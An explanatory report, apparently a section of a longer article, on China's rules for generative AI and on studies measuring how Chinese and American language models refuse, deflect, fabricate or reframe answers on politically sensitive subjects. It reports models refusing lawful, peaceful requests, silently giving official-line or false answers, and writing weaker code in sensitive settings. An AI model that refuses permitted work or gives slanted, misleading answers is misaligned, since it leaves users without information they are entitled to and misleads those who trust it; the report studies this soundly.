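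Companies have a reason to aim above the pass marks. With 300 questions, a model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95% would pass the first refusal test slightly more than half the time, because the result depends partly on which questions are drawn. To pass 19 times out of 20, it needs a true rate of nearly 97%. A cautious developer would therefore make Heron a little stricter than the text requires, as long as it still answers enough of the other questions.

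Heron must also scan what its users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The 2024 document set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets companies choose the number but requires them to announce the rule to users.

TC260's version also required at least three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, to sign the assessment report. If Heron later caused problems, the authorities would know who had signed.

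### Audits and the register

Companies write their own test questions and could make them too easy, so the regulator runs tests too. In July 2024 Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu reported in the Financial Times that officials were putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI. Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the report at length.

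An employee of a company in Hangzhou said that a special team from the regulator audited it in a conference room at its office. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies what they had done, made changes and passed on the second attempt, a process that took months. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. This is one person's anonymous account, but it fits a system with precise numbers and vague categories, where a company can count its refusals exactly and still not know which answer the inspectors objected to.

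The standard's minimums may also understate how much testing the regulator expects. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, both at least ten times the minimums.

Filing has since become more routine. Beijing's internet regulator offers companies one-on-one guidance. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that 216 large models had completed filing in the city by the end of February.

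The national register has two levels. Companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer their own model, and register with a local office if their app calls a model already on file. By the end of 2025, 748 services had filed and 435 apps had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The agency's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists totals of 1,245 filings and 955 registrations as of 31 October 2026. The 497 new filings in those ten months exceed the 446 in all of 2025. Every app must show users which model it runs on and that model's filing number.

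Foreign companies file too. In November 2026 a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported that Apple Intelligence had completed filing for tablets and laptops.

The notice lists only successes, so it gives no failure rate. The growth shows that the rules have not stopped Chinese companies from launching AI services, but it cannot show what those services would have said without the rules.

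### The state makes companies do the censoring

A company's duties continue after filing. If Heron produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the company to stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If users break the law with Heron, the company must warn or restrict them, keep the records and report the violation. Under Article 19, it must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

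The state delegates enforcement by making companies do the censoring and punishing those that fail. This saves the government from having to read billions of conversations. It also makes companies err on the side of blocking in cases the government has never considered, because they would rather annoy some customers than risk having their service shut down.

The regulator also enforces these rules through campaigns. Cao's *China announces nationwide campaign against AI misuse* (2025) describes the first one on AI, a three-month drive that began in April 2025. Officials first targeted illegal apps and missing labels, then impersonation, rumors and pornography. In Shanghai, they directed platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili to remove offending content. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) lists six targets there, including unregistered AI services,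 "undressing" tools and unauthorized voice cloning.

The first phase of the 2025 campaign removed more than 960,000 items (Xinhua, *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). The equivalent phase in 2026 was much larger, dealing with more than 14,000 AI products and removing over 6 million items (Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, 2026). Officials looked for unfiled models, weak content filters and other faults, and also took down nine open-source datasets.

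The same report describes how companies responded. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. Zhipu built a review model to catch conversations in which a user's intention changes halfway through. DeepSeek added software that looks for abnormal samples while it collects and prepares training data, to stop outsiders from secretly manipulating the model. Huawei's app store began checking whether AI apps had filed.

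The 6 million items should not all be counted as political censorship. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists seven groups of example cases from the second phase, and none is openly political. They include fake disaster footage, celebrities' faces put on other people's bodies, disturbing cartoons aimed at children, and software that runs large numbers of fake accounts. Another group, accounts that used AI to remake classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with vulgar plots, is closer to policing taste. But the authorities chose the examples, and they would have little reason to publicize any removal of criticism of Xi.

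### Services outside the rules, and models sold abroad

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A bank, for example, can run a model for its own analysts without filing it, although China's other laws still apply to what the analysts publish.

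The Measures also would not cover a Chinese company that offered a chatbot only in Brazil, so they would not require it to promote socialist values there. Article 20 does let the regulator have foreign services blocked if they break the rules inside China.

Chinese law lets a company build one model for China and a less restricted one for export. Whether a company does so depends mostly on cost and caution. The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so a company that complies has probably trained some of the censorship into the weights. That censorship would remain when the model is used abroad, even though no rule requires it there.

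Some evidence suggests that the two markets are not neatly separate. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots through accounts set to a New York location, and all three kept to Beijing's official line on China's political system and territorial claims. The test used prompts in simplified Chinese, however, so it provides little evidence of how the same chatbots answer an American who writes in English.

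Inside China, the rules also apply to models that run on a phone. The 2025 standard requires a module on the device that checks the model's output against a keyword list and updates the list when the phone is online. The regulator announced seven such phone services in July 2026, and another three filed in September and October.

### Where political control gives way to ordinary regulation

China began regulating algorithms before ChatGPT existed. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide for companies by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, starts with the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. These rules bar shopping apps from unfairly charging some customers more based on their habits, let users switch off personalized feeds, and require services to have a restricted mode for minors. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers cloned voices, virtual people and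 other synthetic media, followed in January 2023.

On 10 April 2026, the regulator and four other departments issued rules for chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. The rules came into force in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree. Providers have to manage safety from launch until they shut the service down. They may not pass users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

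The 2025 standard has many rules of this kind. Companies need people's consent before training on their personal information, and must let users keep their chats out of training, ideally within four clicks. Parents must be able to limit how long a child uses a service. The English translation's editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

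A rough way to separate the two kinds of rule is to check whether a rule protects identifiable people, such as a customer who pays too much, a singer whose voice a stranger clones or a child who cannot stop talking to a chatbot. The ban on "harming the nation's image" protects no such person and only restricts answers the government dislikes.

Some rules both protect users and help the state police them. Labels on AI-generated videos help viewers spot fakes, but The Wall Street Journal reports that they also make content traceable, which helps the authorities punish whoever spreads it. The privacy rules likewise protect Chinese users better against companies than against the state. Article 11 prohibits companies from illegally handing over users' chats, but Article 14 requires them to report users who break the law.

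### Official reasons and human rights objections

The stated aims of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of AI and to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. One argument for regulating early is the scale of use. China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) reports 602 million users in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

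The government also has a political motive for these rules. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes officials who see AI as vital to the economy but fear that chatbots could threaten the party's rule.

In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) say China's rules produce "censorship by design". They work for The Future of Free Speech, a research center at Vanderbilt University, and helped to produce a ranking of AI speech policies that placed China last of six jurisdictions and the United States first. They mainly object that terms such as "social order" and "social morality" give officials and courts almost unlimited discretion. They also argue that the restrictions begin with the training data.

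Article 7 requires training data from "lawful sources", a phrase whose meaning is disputed. On a plain reading, it might mean only that companies should not steal data, but Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) takes it to exclude anything the authorities censor. The 2024 technical document supports this broader reading, because it expressly banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard has no such clause, but its 5% rule and filtering requirement can keep out much of the same material.

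Most of the 31 risks are ones that any government might worry about, but in practice the emphasis seems to be more political. In the reporting that Axios cites, roughly half of the questions that models had to decline concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The rules also restrict speech more strongly than they protect it. The regulator can shut down a service for giving answers it should have refused, while the limit on refusals is a target for companies and gives individual users no right to an answer.

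Chinese officials disagree about how strict to be. Some are reluctant to regulate heavily in case the country's AI falls into the second tier, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) see a cycle in which Beijing tightens ideological control when it feels strong and puts growth first when it feels weak. DeepSeek succeeded while the economy was struggling, so Beijing now has reasons to do both. In July 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up work on a national AI law, which would give the government a chance to define the political terms in its rules more narrowly or to make them permanent.

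## What Chinese models refuse, omit and distort

China's rules push companies to make their chatbots refuse some political questions and answer others within official limits. Researchers can see how far companies have gone by asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions and comparing the answers.

### Nine models and 145 questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026), Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 topics that the Chinese government suppresses or on which it allows only certain views. Some are protests and other events censored on social media, and some come from Human Rights Watch's reports on China. The rest are Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese-language site in 2015.

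Each question began "Please tell me about" and named a person, event, law or organization. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so Pan and Xu asked each one in 100 separate conversations, for a total of 14,500 answers per model in each language. (Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese, gave fewer.) They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human judges more than 90% of the time.

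For questions in Chinese, the results were:

| Model | Year | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | about 8% |
| American models (GPT and Llama) | 2023–2025 | 0–2.8% | 6–10% (GPT only) |

BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by questions about Uyghurs and Tibetans, and then local protests. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies, for which an official account exists. The other Chinese models' refusals followed roughly the same order.

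Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, but this evidence is weaker. The supplement by Pan and Xu shows that, with refusals removed, ChatGLM's answers averaged about 450 characters, longer than GPT-4's. Much of the remaining gap comes from one American model, GPT-4o, whose answers ran to nearly 1,000 characters.

### Answers that miss the facts

Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to say that she is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot did much worse on this measure than the American models. The error rates of BaiChuan and ChatGLM were only about two percentage points above GPT-3.5's, a difference that chance could explain. BaiChuan's low rate may partly reflect its refusals, which can't count as inaccurate answers.

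The inaccurate answers followed three patterns:

- **Refutation** disputes the question. When Pan and Xu asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist.
- **Avoidance** leaves out the main point. A question about internet censorship produced an answer about lawful management of the internet, with no mention of the Great Firewall.
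- **Fabrication** replaces the facts with invented ones. Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, became "a Japanese scientist" known for work on nuclear weapons.

Fabrication is the hardest of these to interpret, because models also invent biographies for people who rarely appear in their training data. The false answer about Liu may have been an ordinary error of this kind. But if one of China's most famous dissidents rarely appeared in the model's training data, censorship of the Chinese internet is a likely reason.

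### Why the gap does not prove its cause

Companies might not be censoring to satisfy the regulator. Chinese developers train on different text, their customers may want different things, and some had less money, computing power and expertise than OpenAI.

To test these explanations, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. If a model refused only because of its Chinese training text, it should answer far more freely in English. The models refused less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

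They also looked separately at 30 milder subjects, including Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the Great Chinese Famine and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused much less on these and came far closer to the American ones, whereas a model that refuses because it is technically weak should refuse these too.

This second test is better at ruling out weak technology as an explanation than at ruling out missing training text. Pan and Xu treated a subject as mild only after checking that the Chinese search engine Baidu returned information about it, so the mild subjects were also the ones most likely to appear in a Chinese model's training data.

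ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the sample from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, which suggests the rules may have increased censorship. But that is one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might also explain why it censored less.

They therefore don't claim to have proved that regulation causes the refusals. They only observed existing models, and Chinese developers differ from American ones in law, data, money and customers all at once. A company that built two versions of the same model, one for the Chinese regulator and one for a market without such rules, would provide better evidence.

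Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces, so the study also misses some of what ordinary users encounter. When they tried Ernie Bot by hand, the app responded to some questions by suggesting a change of topic and erasing the conversation.

### What newer models do

Three of the four Chinese models in the study date from 2023, which is old for this technology. Later tests still show censorship, but the amount varies widely by company and language.

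CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones in 2025. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers as the American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The government had an interest in this result. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced it with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates".

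CAISI's next test is more convincing because some of its results go against that interest. In November 2025 CAISI measured how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with a list of Communist Party talking points. It did so about 26% of the time in Chinese, as often as the most censored DeepSeek model CAISI had tested. It agreed 7% of the time in English and even less often in Spanish and Arabic.

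*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether newer models will help with influence campaigns, comparing requests based on harmless claims with requests based on claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the first kind and 18% of the second. Kimi K3's compliance was 64 percentage points lower for the second kind. The drop was less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claim criticized China. A buyer who looked only at refusals could mistake DeepSeek's censorship for caution about propaganda.

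### From open refusals to official answers

A refusal at least tells users they have reached a limit, so they can look elsewhere. Researchers call an open refusal, an error message or an empty answer **hard censorship**. **Soft censorship** is an answer that omits information, deflects the question or repeats an official line without saying so.

DeepSeek-R1 makes soft censorship easier to study because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its answers. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material that Chinese censors have removed. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error or a blank. For another 72 (11%), the reasoning contained words from the question but the answer contained none of them. By this measure, questions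 about the legal system, politics and history showed the most censorship, while those about technology and the environment showed none.

The figure of 12 understates how often DeepSeek openly refused. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks in that group, so a polite apology after relevant reasoning would fall among the 72. Differences in counting and in the questions asked help explain why Pan and Xu found a refusal rate of 36%.

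Qiu and colleagues' control group is also small. They found no censorship on 20 ordinary topics, but even if 11% of ordinary topics produced off-topic answers, a sample of 20 would include no such topics about one time in ten.

To estimate what R1 would have answered if it had followed its own reasoning, they gave that reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared the two models' answers. R1 often left out words that V3 used, such as "transparency" and "objective". On broad social themes, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did, and both words are favorites of the party newspaper, the People's Daily. The missing words are better evidence, since "innovation" is common in all sorts of policy writing.

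Two studies from 2026 suggest that soft censorship has grown while open refusals have declined, at least at one company. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) paired 32 questions about China with similar ones about Western events. For example, he matched a question about Tiananmen with one about Kent State, where American soldiers shot students in 1970. Of the 46 models tested, 38 gave usable results, and only four of those censored the Chinese questions much more often than the Western ones. Three were Chinese, including Baidu's Ernie, and the fourth was Amazon's Nova. Several well-known Chinese models, including Kimi K2, showed little difference.

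Frank's results also show how unreliable small tests can be. With eight questions, Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than Western ones, but with 32 questions the gap fell to nine points.

Some models that did not refuse to answer gave propaganda instead. Two people read 128 Chinese-language answers from four small models and marked propaganda in 94% of those from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 78% of those from a DeepSeek model. Zhipu's GLM-4 produced no propaganda and answered accurately 88% of the time. Companies under the same law can evidently produce very different models.

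In a test of only 16 Chinese-language questions, the 2024 Qwen model refused one, the 2025 model refused four, and the 2026 model refused none. Meanwhile, an automated judge's score for official framing rose from 4.33 to 5, the top of its scale.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found a similar change on a much larger scale. They tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials. They counted an answer as official framing if it promoted the Chinese government's account over the documented record, for example by describing the tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade.

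| Qwen model | Refused | Official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A search for refusal phrases caught only 4.6% of the answers with official framing, so an audit that relies on such phrases would miss nearly all of these answers. Newer Qwen models wrote about four times as much as older ones, which gave them more room for the official account.

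The overall comparison between Chinese and other models is less certain. Official framing was 3.2 times as common in the Chinese models as in the others with Claude as the judge, and 1.6 times as common with GPT-5.5. Each judge caught fewer than half of the cases that most human experts flagged. But the experts often disagreed with one another, because whether an answer advances an official narrative partly depends on interpretation.

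China's 5% limit on needless refusals may help explain the change over time, but neither study shows that Alibaba retrained its models because of the limit. Both studies track only the Qwen family, and two other leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, still refused often in *InfoOps Bench* in 2026.

### Refusals that follow the state's priorities

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together to act. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether language models make the same distinction. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, that differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

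Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign democracy and 29% of those about the invented country. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organizing a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it declined and pointed the user toward official channels. Comparing a single model's responses gives stronger evidence than comparing countries, because the model's general caution is the same in all three versions of the request.

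The models also refused more when a request involved organizing people:

| Request | Express an opinion | Organize others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 24% refused | 54% refused |
| Opposes the government | 42% refused | 66% refused |

Chinese models were more likely to refuse help with a pro-government rally than with a statement criticizing the government. This fits the earlier research, which concluded that the state fears organized action more than criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone, which is more than that research would predict.

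When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to label the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labeled 95% of such criticism as involving no mobilization, so confusion does not explain the refusals. More likely, the companies are being cautious toward the regulator. Liu and colleagues add that refusing so broadly has a downside for the state, because rulers learn about local problems from the criticism they tolerate.

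When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the answers deflected the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. An English-language audit that counts only refusals will therefore miss much of what Chinese users experience.

Liu and colleagues did not establish that regulation caused any of this. Their broader comparison of political requests with other harmful ones was inconclusive, because the apparent difference between Chinese and American models disappeared when they excluded two of the American models. American models also refused more requests about China than about other places, though far less often than the Chinese models did.

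### Questions about other countries

Censorship in Chinese models can also affect their answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. The answers on food, geography and most economic subjects were fine. On human rights, political opposition or foreign policy, some models ignored the country in question and recited Beijing's positions.

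When CEIAS asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 how Australia viewed the international order, the answer soon turned to China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The subject of a question mattered much more than whether the country it asked about was friendly to Beijing. On the ten worst subjects, content about China substantially displaced the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14% in both languages, whereas Zhipu's GLM-5 went from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin.

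CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and had Claude score the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosting companies, which may add their own instructions. The results therefore show what a user of that service would see, and the original models might behave differently.

Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). An intelligence service has its own reasons to warn about China, but CEIAS, which set out to build on the Estonian test, found the same behavior with questions about dozens of countries.

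### Whether the limits survive outside China

A downloaded Chinese model runs without the company's filters, but several findings show that some censorship remains in the weights. Frank ran nine open-weight models locally and still got propaganda from most of the Chinese ones. R1dacted, an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1, found the same when its researchers ran the weights themselves, CEIAS reports.

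Kimi K3's restrictions come from both Moonshot's interface and the model itself. In *InfoOps Bench*, the interface blocked 55 of 200 requests based on criticism of China (27.5%) before the model could answer. Even if the model would have complied with all 55, this filter would account for at most 27.5 points of the 64-point drop, so more than half of the drop must come from the model.

A result for DeepSeek-R1 points the other way. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models. The copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference. Amazon might have changed the model, or its setup might avoid whatever triggers the censorship. The answers users get from an open-weight model can therefore depend on who hosts it.

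Developers can also remove censorship on purpose, as Perplexity did when it trained R1 further. Training a new model on a Chinese model's output may not pass on the censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes an experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a smaller model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, then tested both on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the smaller model wrote that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

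CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It had built the new model for financial reasoning, and a model trained on answers about option prices is unlikely to pick up a view on Xinjiang. Training on DeepSeek's answers about history or politics could produce a different result. CTGT also sells custom models, although it says these do not use Chinese ones.

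Censorship can therefore be removed, but someone has to notice it and want to remove it. Most developers adapt a model for a narrow purpose and have no reason to test what it writes about Tibet. Pan and Xu mention such concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. The risk is greatest with soft censorship, because a fluent answer gives the developer no sign that anything needs fixing.

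Albergotti points out that a developer who can easily retrain a model to remove censorship can also remove its safeguards against hacking.

### How much ordinary use this affects

All of these studies deliberately test sensitive subjects, so their percentages apply only to questions on those subjects. None of them measures how often ordinary users ask such questions, but the share is probably small. A student who uses Qwen for algebra, for example, may never see it refuse a political question or distort the answer.

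Even if only a small share of questions are politically sensitive, refusals and distortions can affect many answers. If each of China's 602 million generative AI users asked one question a day and one question in 1,000 was politically sensitive, there would be about 600,000 sensitive questions a day. A model that refused or distorted a third of its answers to them would affect about 200,000 answers a day.

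Censorship also affects requests that users wouldn't consider political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a politically sensitive setting, such as a customer in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%, a connection programmers would have no reason to suspect.

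Refusals and false answers also harm some users more than others. Pan and Xu argue that politically informed users often ask sensitive questions mainly to test the system and learn little from a refusal. Someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo and asks who he was may get a false answer and have no reason to doubt it. Sensitive questions also become more common when accurate answers matter most, such as on the day a protest begins in the user's city.

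Someone in Nairobi who doubts a Chinese model's answer can check it against Wikipedia or an American chatbot, but someone in Chengdu would need to get around the Great Firewall to do the same, because the alternatives approved in China are subject to the same rules.

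## Political limits found in American models

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that American models often don't answer political questions freely. Some of their limits match the wishes of foreign governments. This seems to conflict with the premise that a model carries the politics of the country that made it, which would lead American models to answer freely whichever government a question concerned. Chinese models fit the premise better, since they avoid or distort the subjects that the Chinese state wants them to.

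### Chinese state media in the training text

Companies train language models on web text, some of which governments write. In May 2026 *Nature* published six linked studies of the effects. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues focused on state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected. They collected 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers had run on the central government's orders, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

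The researchers then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public dataset for training models. Of its 189 million Chinese documents, about 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long runs of words with the state articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the official wording had spread elsewhere on the web.

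The matches outnumber documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site by 41 to one. This ratio somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence, because other websites copy its text. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to one.

The search shows that a widely used kind of training data contains a lot of Chinese state text. It probably understates the amount, since the two collections cover only part of what the state scripts. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the search cannot show what their models learned from.

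The researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state media, each 20 words long. The models finished between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they finished phrases common on the Chinese web. Official prose is formulaic, so a model might guess the ending, but the researchers estimated that the state media phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. The models had therefore very likely seen them in training. However, a model can reproduce a slogan without favoring its message in other responses, so this test does not show that state media changed any answers.

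To show that experimentally, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, a small open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, because outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude. They made three versions by continuing its pretraining on scripted news, on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, or on ordinary Chinese web text. They then asked each version questions about Chinese politics in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether the new or the original model's answer was more favorable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the new model's answer about half the time.

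After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Two other kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model agreed that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country.

This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training text and measured the result, so it gives the best evidence of cause and effect. But the training conditions were unrealistic. The model received scripted news with no other text mixed in, and at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have the most influence. CulturaX contains about 60 other Chinese documents for each one that matched state media. The experiment therefore shows which way such text shifts a model, but not how much it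 has shifted commercial models.

### The same question in two languages

If state media influences commercial models, the effect should be strongest when people write to them in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to China 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 53%, about what guessing would produce.

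With an AI judge in place of the assistants, the figures were:

| Model | Chinese question got the more pro-China answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 84% |
| Claude Opus | 88% |

Each company's larger model showed the bigger gap, so making models more capable does not remove it. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked in English whether China is a democracy, replied that people generally don't consider it one, but when asked in Chinese, replied that this depends on the definition of democracy.

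The gap also appeared with 822 questions that Chinese speakers had asked ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, so the researchers' phrasing did not cause it. However, all of these questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and the test did not measure how often people ask such questions.

A gap between a model's answers in different languages also does not prove that the state caused it. Chinese writers might be warmer about their own country than English-speaking ones are, even without government influence. But several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, with no clear pattern for Britain or the United States, which counts against that explanation. Friendly official coverage might explain the warmth toward North Korea, which patriotism would not obviously produce.

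The researchers then studied 37 countries besides China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four models about each country's politics in English and in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer favored its government. In the freest countries, the two answers were similar or the local one was slightly more critical. The trend did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so these languages do not make models more favorable to governments in general.

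This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from Finland or Norway in other ways. In a language with little text online, official sources could dominate even without censorship because few others publish in it. This may partly explain the correlation. Waight and colleagues found signs of something like this in public health information about vaccine schedules.

All the commercial models in the paper were obsolete by the time it appeared. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the findings held when the researchers repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5. The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence the models.

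American models still differ greatly from Chinese ones on these subjects. Waight and colleagues compared answers that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote in Chinese, and DeepSeek's was more favorable to China on 99% of the questions. State media may tilt an American model's answers, but the country where a company operates matters a great deal for questions about that country's government.

### Requests to criticize a ruler

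American models sometimes refuse outright, too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether ten models from six companies would help a user criticize those in power. The Board is a panel of independent experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta pays for it through a trust. The study included Meta's model, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

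In March 2026 the Board asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick aimed at four targets in each of ten places, such as the leader, the office and the government. Five of the places enforce laws against criticizing authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or rarely use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board made every request five times. It wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, and nobody involved was subject to Thai or Chinese law. It also switched off the cloud providers' extra content filters.

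On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board's report gives these figures for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Company | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
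| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The overall gap remains without the two DeepSeek models. The eight American models average about 16% and 34%, with each model counted equally. A model's nationality is a poor guide to how often it refuses to criticize restrictive governments. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often than either DeepSeek model, while Grok never refused. Google's two models also behaved quite differently, although the same company built them under the same laws.

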